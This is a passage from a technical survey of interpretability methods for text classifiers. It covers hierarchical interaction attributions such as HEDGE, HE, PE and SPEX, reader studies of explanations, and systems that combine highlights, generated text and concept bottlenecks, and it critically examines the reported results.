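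In a separate test that did involve phrases, the researchers took the highest-scoring segment, scattered its words at random through the rest of the text, and measured the fall in probability, because the words should matter more together than apart. For the LSTM, the falls with HEDGE's segments were 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, slightly larger than the 0.015 and 0.038 with ACD's. For BERT, the falls with HEDGE's segments were 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB. BERT may combine words more than the LSTM does, but it may also react more strongly to any scrambled sentence, and the test included no randomly chosen segments for comparison.

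Nine crowd workers then tried to guess the LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB reviews. They saw the text and the highest-scoring word or phrase from each method, up to five words long, and could answer that they couldn't tell. Their guesses matched the prediction 89 per cent of the time with HEDGE, 85 per cent with LIME, 82 per cent with leave-one-out and 68 per cent with ACD. The lead over LIME is narrow, considering that HEDGE could show several words where a word-scoring method showed one. The workers didn't see the trees, so the study didn't test whether people can follow them.

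HEDGE's phrases were less helpful for guessing the predictions of more accurate models. The workers' guesses matched 84 per cent of the CNN's predictions and 75 per cent of BERT's, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possibility is that five words are too few to convey what BERT used.

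### Words that interact at a distance

ACD and HEDGE only group adjacent words. Jin and colleagues found some support for this, since replacing more of the surrounding words improved their scores at first but soon stopped helping. Their evidence came from single texts, but in natural language inference the words that matter can be in different sentences. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* gives an example where one sentence contains "has a buffet" and the other ends in "available". The key combination is "has a" with "available", which a method limited to adjacent words can't isolate.

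HE, the method in that preprint, therefore allows any two groups to merge. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, later published it under a new title. HE starts from single words and repeatedly merges the pair with the strongest interaction. It defines the interaction as how much each group's score changes when the other group is missing:

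|score(A) − score(A without B)| + |score(B) − score(B without A)|

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.85 for "never fails", 0.35 for "never", 0.20 for "fails" and 0.50 for neither. With leave-one-out scores, "fails" changes the probability by 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 when "never" is present and by 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 when it isn't, a difference of 0.80. The difference for "never" is also 0.80, and the two sum to an interaction of 1.60. Because HE uses absolute values, a strong reversal in either direction counts as a strong interaction.

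On BERT classifiers for film-review sentences and inference, deleting or padding the words HE scored highest lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of 62.8 points, compared with 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD. Part of HE's lead could come from having more groups to choose from, since even a version that merged words at random did slightly better than word scores on some of the film-review tests. But random merging didn't help on inference, and HE beat a version of itself limited to neighbouring groups on both datasets, so the evidence that distant combinations matter is fairly good.

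However, the trees are harder to draw, because a group such as "has a … available" isn't a continuous passage. Ju and colleagues therefore list one newly formed group at each level instead of bracketing the sentence. They state that people find these explanations easy to understand, but report no test with readers.

HE is also expensive. An eleven-word sentence has ten neighbouring pairs and 55 pairs in all, and the number of scores HE must compute grows with the square of the length. The Poincaré method, *PE*, reduces the work in three steps:

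1. It places the words in a hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits tree structures. One trained projection puts words close to the label they support, and another arranges them according to the grammar of the sentence.
2. It estimates each word's contribution with a single leave-one-out comparison instead of averaging over many combinations.
3. It sorts pairs of words by a cost that combines these contributions and distances, then joins the cheapest pairs first, much as an engineer might connect towns with the least cable.

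The table gives the average time to build one tree for a Yelp review.

| Method | Can group distant words | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | no | 70.3 |
| HE with LIME | yes | 20.4 |
| HE with leave-one-out | yes | 16.2 |
| PE | yes | 2.2 |

By these figures, PE is about nine times as fast as HE with LIME, although the paper's text gives a figure of six. PE also did much better on the deletion test, where removing its top-scoring words from film-review sentences lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.328, compared with 0.135 for HE with LIME and 0.111 for HEDGE. That gap needs checking, because HEDGE scored 0.479 on similar sentences in its own paper. The two studies may have set up the test or the method differently.

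The speed also puts faithfulness at risk. A single leave-one-out comparison can miss an important word if another word conveys the same information. Grammar helps determine the shape of the tree, whether or not the classifier used it. With the same classifier and the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", PE grouped "center" with "temperature", "the" and "earth" when the weight on grammar was 0.5, but left "center" out when the weight was zero. Grammatical groups are probably easier to read, but a reader can't tell which of them come from the classifier.

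### Checking the scores against known rules

Researchers can also test the scores on a model whose behaviour they already know. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on normal reviews plus single words with the wrong labels. The resulting model was as accurate on reviews as the original, but labelled single words the opposite way.

Scoring a phrase by showing it alone then worked very poorly. The correlation with the standard fell from 0.68 to −0.38 for words and from 0.56 to 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases. HEDGE's margin also comes from showing each segment alone, so it should be vulnerable to the same failure. Although the trick model is artificial, ordinary training also doesn't teach a classifier how to treat "fails" on its own.

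An artificial language allows a stricter test, because its rules fix the right answer for every pair. Suppose a valid string has four letters, each drawn from a set of four, and its first and last letters match, as in "b d a b". A model has learned the rule perfectly, and a random letter replaces any letter that a test removes. The model accepts the string with a probability of 1 if both end letters are present, and 0.25 if one or both are missing. The interaction between the end letters is

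1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75

and every other pair has an interaction of 0. A list of leave-one-out scores would give each end letter 0.75, which shows that both matter but not that they have to match. HEDGE would have the end letters together only in the complete string, before its first cut.

In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) evaluates interaction methods on formal languages of this general kind, then applies them to a model trained on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. If a method can't recover a simple known rule, there is little reason to trust that it has found an unknown one in English. Jumelet also concludes that interpretability should be evaluated with care. Success on an artificial language is only a minimum requirement, because English has far more rules, many with exceptions, and a model can get the right answers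 by a different rule from the intended one.

### Interactions in large language models

The methods described so far explain small classifiers and mostly short texts. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and testing each one on a large language model requires running the model again with words removed. *SPEX* (2025) can find interactions among more than 1,000 words or passages without testing every group.

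SPEX treats each word as a switch that is on or off, and the model's output as a function of the switches. Mathematically, any such function is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each possible group of words (a Fourier decomposition). For "never" and "fails", the term for the pair is

¼ (0.85 − 0.35 − 0.20 + 0.50) = 0.20

which is a quarter of the interaction in the same probabilities. Nobody could compute all the terms for a long prompt, so SPEX assumes that almost all of them are close to zero. It chooses in advance which sets of words to mask, runs the model on each masked version, and recovers the few large terms with techniques from channel coding, the field that finds and corrects errors in transmitted messages.

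In tests on sentiment and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, SPEX did significantly better than other methods at predicting the model's output, choosing influential words to remove, and recovering interactions. HotpotQA is a good test because its questions require facts from more than one document, so the pieces of text that interact are seldom next to each other. SPEX can fail if a model relies on very many interactions at once, and it may still need too many runs when the model is slow or expensive. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), makes 90% fewer calls to the language model for a similar level of faithfulness.

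The same 2026 paper questions how researchers judged the interactions that SPEX found on HotpotQA. The researchers compared these interactions with supporting facts marked by annotators, but the annotations are a flat set of words, with no record of which ones belong together. Suppose a question asks in which country a film's director was born, and one document names the director while another gives the birthplace. An annotator highlights both facts, so a method that lists them separately would overlap with the highlights just as well as one that finds their interaction.

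SPEX also produces a set of interacting groups instead of a tree, and the groups can overlap. The SPEX paper lists as an open question how much people can understand from such interactions. The method needs only the model's outputs, so researchers can apply it to almost any language model, but they have tried it on only a few datasets.

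## The four families compared with readers and combined in one system

A highlight, a written reason, a list of concepts and a tree could all explain the same prediction about a film review. They differ in what a reader can assume and what must be tested first. In the table, (D) marks entries that follow from the design and (E) marks entries that rest on experiments.

| Family | What the reader sees | What the architecture guarantees | What needs testing | Data needed | Cost |
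|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive rationales | Words from the input (D) | The predictor receives only these words, if masking comes before the network mixes words (D) | Whether the selection encodes the label, and whether each word mattered (D) | Texts with labels (D) | 1 to 9 points of F1 for FRESH (E) |
| Abstractive rationales | New sentences (D) | Nothing if the label comes first; the text fixes the label only if the classifier sees nothing else (D) | Whether the text mentions what influenced the label (D) | Human explanations, or a prompt for a large model (D) | Accuracy on MNLI of 61.3% for NILE using texts only, 79.3% for an ordinary classifier (E) |
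| Concepts | Concepts, sometimes with excerpts (D) | In a strict bottleneck, the label follows from the concept scores (D) | Whether each score contains only what its name describes (D) | Labels, and often concept labels from people or a language model (D) | On news topics, 4.6 points of accuracy for EDUCE and 0.4 for concept adapters (E) |
| Hierarchies | A tree of scored phrases (D) | The original model stays unchanged, but the scores may be wrong (D) | Whether scores and interactions match the model's behaviour (D) | A trained model and a text (D) | 2.2 to 70.3 seconds per Yelp review (E) |

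The figures in the cost column come from different models, tasks and years, so they can't be used to rank the families. None of the source studies compares all four families on the same model and task.

That comparison would be hard to set up, because a generator and predictor, a concept bottleneck and a tree for BERT would explain three different models. Researchers could explain a single model if they used only post hoc methods: top-scoring words, concepts found in its activations, an explanation it writes when prompted, and a tree. But then they would leave out the designs that offer guarantees.

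### What readers like and what they decide

Readers may like an explanation that doesn't teach them how the model works, and even if they understand the model, they may still make bad decisions. Jingyi Sun uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. In three studies from 2026, people saw explanations of text classifiers, but only two of the studies measured their decisions.

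In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model with 14 billion parameters had predicted from two documents whether each claim was true or false, and half of its predictions were wrong. Participants saw the prediction and a certainty percentage, and could click to open the documents. They had five minutes to choose between using the prediction and doing more research.

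One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The verdict explanation was that the claim misrepresents a quotation, and that a windmill on a good site can generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed passages that made the model more or less certain that the claim was false.

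| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Decisions in which people used the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

Readers liked the written explanations and used them, but didn't make better decisions. The three groups accepted a correct prediction or declined a wrong one 69.6, 68.3 and 68.7 per cent of the time. How often they accepted predictions did not differ statistically significantly between groups.

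Readers who had an explanation opened fewer documents, probably because it summarised them. This saves time when the summary is right. But when the prediction was wrong, the explanation still supported it, and readers who skipped the documents were less likely to notice the error.

Warren and colleagues emphasise the documents, which people used in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They conclude that access to evidence lets people assess AI output more critically. That is plausible, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have decided without them. The setup also pushed people towards the AI. In early trials with no time limit, participants often read the documents and ignored the explanations, so the researchers added a limit and changed the question.

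People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less often (−0.29), though this doesn't establish which came first. Trust also correlated positively with accepting predictions across all participants (0.425), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups barely differed in average trust or acceptance, so these figures are very unlikely to all be right.

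A study of fake product reviews adds highlights to the comparison. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story, believable emotion and a likely motive. The researchers turned these cues into prompts for a language model, which wrote explanations of a classifier's decisions.

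Naveed and colleagues showed 166 people these texts and word highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a network's output back to its input words. Participants rated both on understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort. The researchers report advantages for the texts on the first five.

These ratings measure whether readers liked the explanations, found them supportive and felt they understood, not whether they detected more fake reviews. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the texts are sentences rather than highlights and concern cues that people already care about. Those cues came from interviews, so an explanation may cite a review's believable emotion when the classifier relied on something else. In that case, a high persuasiveness score is a reason to worry. The researchers don't claim that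 written explanations are better in general.

The clearest evidence on decisions comes from concept bottlenecks. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran one study with text and one with images. In the text study, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, including "time pressure", "reply request" and "operational tone". It classified eight of each person's ten emails correctly.

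In the image study, 342 people sorted birds into two species of sparrow using concepts such as "striped chest". The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

For emails, any support from the model helped, but adding concepts made no significant difference overall. The best groups were only three percentage points more accurate than the model, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

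The concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who could see the concepts but not change them classified 68 per cent of those emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. Judging from the averages, both groups were about 87 per cent accurate on the emails the model got right, so the concepts seem to have made people more critical of wrong predictions without making them doubt correct ones. The p-value was 0.047, though, so the result needs repeating.

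Changing the concepts did little for participants' accuracy on the emails. They were 82 per cent accurate on emails where they made a change and 83 per cent accurate where they didn't. They corrected 22 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and changed 9 per cent of the correctly detected ones. More than a third of participants never changed a concept. Bogani and colleagues blame vague concepts, which makes sense because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

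A visual concept such as a striped chest is easier to check. In the bird task, people were 88 per cent accurate on images where they changed a concept and 79 per cent accurate on the rest. The contrast suggests that corrections work better when a reader can verify the concept at a glance, although people who change concepts may simply be more careful, and results on images may not carry over to text.

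None of the three studies tested understanding by asking people to predict the model's output. The small older studies of HEDGE and SelfExplain did, but HEDGE's readers never saw a full tree. There is still no good evidence about whether a full tree helps people understand a text classifier.

### Highlighting words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases

Researchers can compare forms of explanation more cheaply by using automatic measures. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, did this for three kinds of highlight. Take the earlier premise about an adult who holds a stick and the hypothesis that an adult is walking away, empty-handed. The three kinds might give:

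- single words: "stick" and "empty-handed", each with its own score
- a word pair: "stick" with "empty-handed", with one score for the two together
- a phrase pair: "holds a stick" with "walking away, empty-handed"

The pairs always join one part of the input to the other. To find the phrases, the method builds a network of words, with stronger links between words that interact more. A clustering algorithm then groups the strongly linked words, and neighbouring words in a group become a phrase. Like a hierarchy, this method gives an interaction its own score, but it does not build a tree.

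Jingyi Sun and colleagues tested two models, BERT and BART, on two tasks: inference between sentences (SNLI) and fact-checking (FEVER). They calculated the scores with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, giving twelve comparisons in total. In each, they gave all three kinds of highlight the same number of distinct words, because a phrase pair would otherwise cover far more text than a single word.

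Deleting single words changed the model's prediction most often in seven of the twelve comparisons, deleting word pairs in five, and deleting phrase pairs in none. But when the model saw only the highlighted words, phrase pairs preserved its prediction best in seven comparisons and single words in three. Phrase pairs also agreed better than single words with what people had marked.

Part of the trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility comes from selecting whole phrases. With a limit of seven words, a single-word method can pick the seven most influential words. The phrase pair has to include "a" and "away" to keep its phrases whole, even if the model hardly uses them. People mark phrases too, so these extra words raise agreement with people, but deleting them does little to change the prediction.

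The evidence on plausibility is weaker than on faithfulness. In the published scores for individual words, single-word highlights agreed with people better than randomly chosen words in only two of the twelve comparisons. Phrase pairs beat random phrase pairs in seven. For BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs from attention scored 78.3 and random ones 77.0. Much of the apparent advantage of phrase pairs could come from selecting whole phrases, regardless of how the model used them.

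A stricter score requires the method to join the same passages that people joined. For BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs from attention scored 57.4, compared with 33.8 for random pairs. On FEVER, the scores were 28.1 and 19.3. So the attention pairs contain some information about which passages belong together, but they match people's choices much less closely than the first score suggests.

The paper also covers two properties closer to comprehensibility. To measure simulatability, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's output from the text and its highlights. When they marked the highlights inside the text, phrase pairs helped most in nine of twelve comparisons by the paper's count, though its tables show ten. That number fell to eight when they listed the highlights after the text, so the lead depends somewhat on presentation.

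The other property is complexity, which the researchers measured as the entropy of the scores:

−Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is one piece's share of the total score. If three pieces have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64. With three equal shares it is 1.10, because nothing stands out. Single words and phrase pairs generally had lower entropy than word pairs. A low value means that a few pieces dominate, which may make a highlight easier to take in, but a single dominant comma would score very well.

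The observers in these tests were models, so the results can't establish which kind of highlight people understand best. But they do give a reason to choose highlights by purpose. Single words would work better for finding every word that influenced a label, while phrase pairs look more suitable for seeing how two passages relate.

### Writing an explanation from highlights

Highlights are easier to test for faithfulness, and written explanations are easier to read, so an obvious idea is to write the text from the highlights. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, do this with a system called G-TEx:

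1. A base model learns to predict labels and nothing else.
2. Its attention weights supply highlights, which can be single words, word pairs or phrase pairs.
3. A program turns the highlights into a graph. Every word is a point, and lines join the highlighted words.
4. A second model, with an extra layer that uses the graph, learns to write both the label and an explanation.

In the main version, the extra layer updates the vector of each word v from its own vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors:

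new h_v = σ(W · [h_v, average of neighbours])

where W contains trained weights and σ is a non-linear function. If a line joins "stick" to "empty-handed", the new vector for "stick" contains some information about "empty-handed" before the model starts writing. The layer sits three quarters of the way through the part of the network that reads the input, and adds less than 0.3 per cent to the model's size.

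Yuan and colleagues ran the inserted-word test with random adjectives on 16 versions of each input. An input fails if the explanation leaves out the adjective in at least one version that changes the label. The table shows failures first as a percentage of inputs whose label changed at least once, then as a percentage of all inputs. Lower numbers are better. ComVE asks which of two statements goes against common sense. All the highlights here are single words.

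| Model and highlights | e-SNLI: changed | e-SNLI: all | ComVE: changed | ComVE: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, none | 47.7 | 17.7 | 92.4 | 69.0 |
| T5, listed after the input | 43.6 | 14.7 | 93.3 | 68.9 |
| T5, through the graph | 33.8 | 11.1 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| BART, none | 57.7 | 22.5 | 91.1 | 70.5 |
| BART, listed after the input | 57.5 | 24.5 | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| BART, through the graph | 44.7 | 14.8 | 87.9 | 58.3 |

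The graph clearly helped on e-SNLI. Explanations mentioned the influential adjective more often, and the graph did better than listing the same highlights after the input.

The ComVE result is less convincing, although it is the source of the paper's headline improvement of 12.18 points (BART's failures fell from 70.5 to 58.3 per cent of all inputs). Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of inputs whose label changed, which fell from about 77 to 66 per cent. Among those inputs, failures fell only from 91.1 to 87.9 per cent. About ten of the twelve points therefore come from the model's labels changing less often, which is useful but doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

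The type of highlight also mattered. T5 failed on about 76 or 77 per cent of ComVE inputs with highlighted word pairs or phrase pairs, compared with 69 per cent without highlights. The first part of every ComVE input is the same question, so linking its words to the statements adds little. On e-SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, phrase pairs worked slightly better than single words.

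The method helped less on a third dataset, ECQA. Using single words reduced T5's failures only from 24.8 to 22.4 per cent of all inputs, and BART failed on every input in every version. The paper describes label accuracy as better than or comparable to that of the ordinary models, but BART's accuracy on ECQA dropped from 56.9 to 52.7 per cent with single words and to 44.4 per cent with phrase pairs.

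Faithful highlights don't guarantee a faithful text, whatever the scores. The highlights explain the base model, while the text is supposed to explain the second model, which has its own weights and makes its own prediction. If the base model relies on "stick" and the second on "empty-handed", a text about the stick would match the highlight but give the wrong reason for the second model's prediction. To check for this, researchers could extract highlights from the second model too and compare the two sets.

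The inserted-adjective test doesn't settle the matter either. If the base model highlights the adjective, the graph makes the second model more likely to write about it, and the explanation passes. Passing is evidence that the second model copied the highlighted word, but it doesn't show whether the adjective changed that model's label for the same reason.

### Adding common sense before writing

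An explanation of why someone with a stick isn't empty-handed has to mention that people hold sticks in their hands, a fact that neither input sentence states. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Majumder and colleagues that adds such facts. It selects the important parts of the input, gets related facts from a separate model of commonsense knowledge, and uses vector representations of those facts to write the explanation.

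This could give the reader the missing link between "stick" and "empty-handed". It also adds a second source of error, because the knowledge model might return a fact that is true and relevant but had no effect on the label. Including that fact would make the explanation look better. Selecting the words faithfully doesn't prevent this, because the fact wasn't in those words.

Yuan and colleagues make a similar objection when they call outside knowledge an "extrinsic" signal. A milder version applies to their own graph, since its highlights come from another model. For the commonsense system, a researcher could replace the fact about holding sticks with an irrelevant one and run the system again. If the explanation changes and the label doesn't, the system used the fact to write the explanation but not to choose the label.

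### Joining a rationale to concepts

A reader needs both a highlight and concept scores to see which concepts the model found and where in the text they came from. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a classifier called CLARITY. CLARITY selects a passage, turns it into a list of concept scores, and predicts the label from the scores.

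For the film sentence, the passage might be "the story never fails to surprise", the concept "strong story" and the label "positive". A reader could follow the steps from passage to concept to label, and could change the concept score to see whether the label changes.

Combining the methods barely reduced accuracy. With BERT, CLARITY scored 90.8 per cent on news topics, 79.1 on restaurant reviews and 96.2 on Yelp reviews, while ordinary BERT scored 91.0, 78.9 and 96.2. The same table gives LIME and SHAP lower accuracy than BERT, which is strange because these methods explain a model without changing its predictions. The main drawback of CLARITY is that training can take up to 3.5 times as long.

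Bailleux and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the passages with a sufficiency test, which checks whether the model gives the same label from the passage alone as from the full text. The labels matched 92 per cent of the time with their selection method and 81 per cent with standard attention.

In CLARITY, unselected words can still influence the concepts because a language model processes the whole text before CLARITY picks out the vectors for the selected passage.

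The concept layer is also less strict than described, because its optional residual connection could let the label depend on information in neither the passage nor the concept scores. However, Bailleux and colleagues can hold this connection fixed when they change a concept score.

Even without that connection, the bottleneck is wide. For DBpedia's 14 categories, CLARITY uses 200 concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1, while EDUCE used only ten binary concepts. The training loss favors concepts that are few and distinct, but it uses no concept labels, so someone would have to add a name like "strong story" afterwards. The concepts also tended to work together rather than as separate features. Concept_12 scored 0.87 or 0.88 for every attribute tested, so a reader can't tell from it whether a reviewer liked the food or the service. Bailleux and colleagues think it may capture sentiment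 in general.

Neither part of such a system can verify the other. CLARITY could fix both problems by encoding the selected words on their own and removing the optional connection. Researchers could then keep the selected passage fixed, replace "flat" with "superb" elsewhere in the sentence, and confirm that every concept score stays the same.
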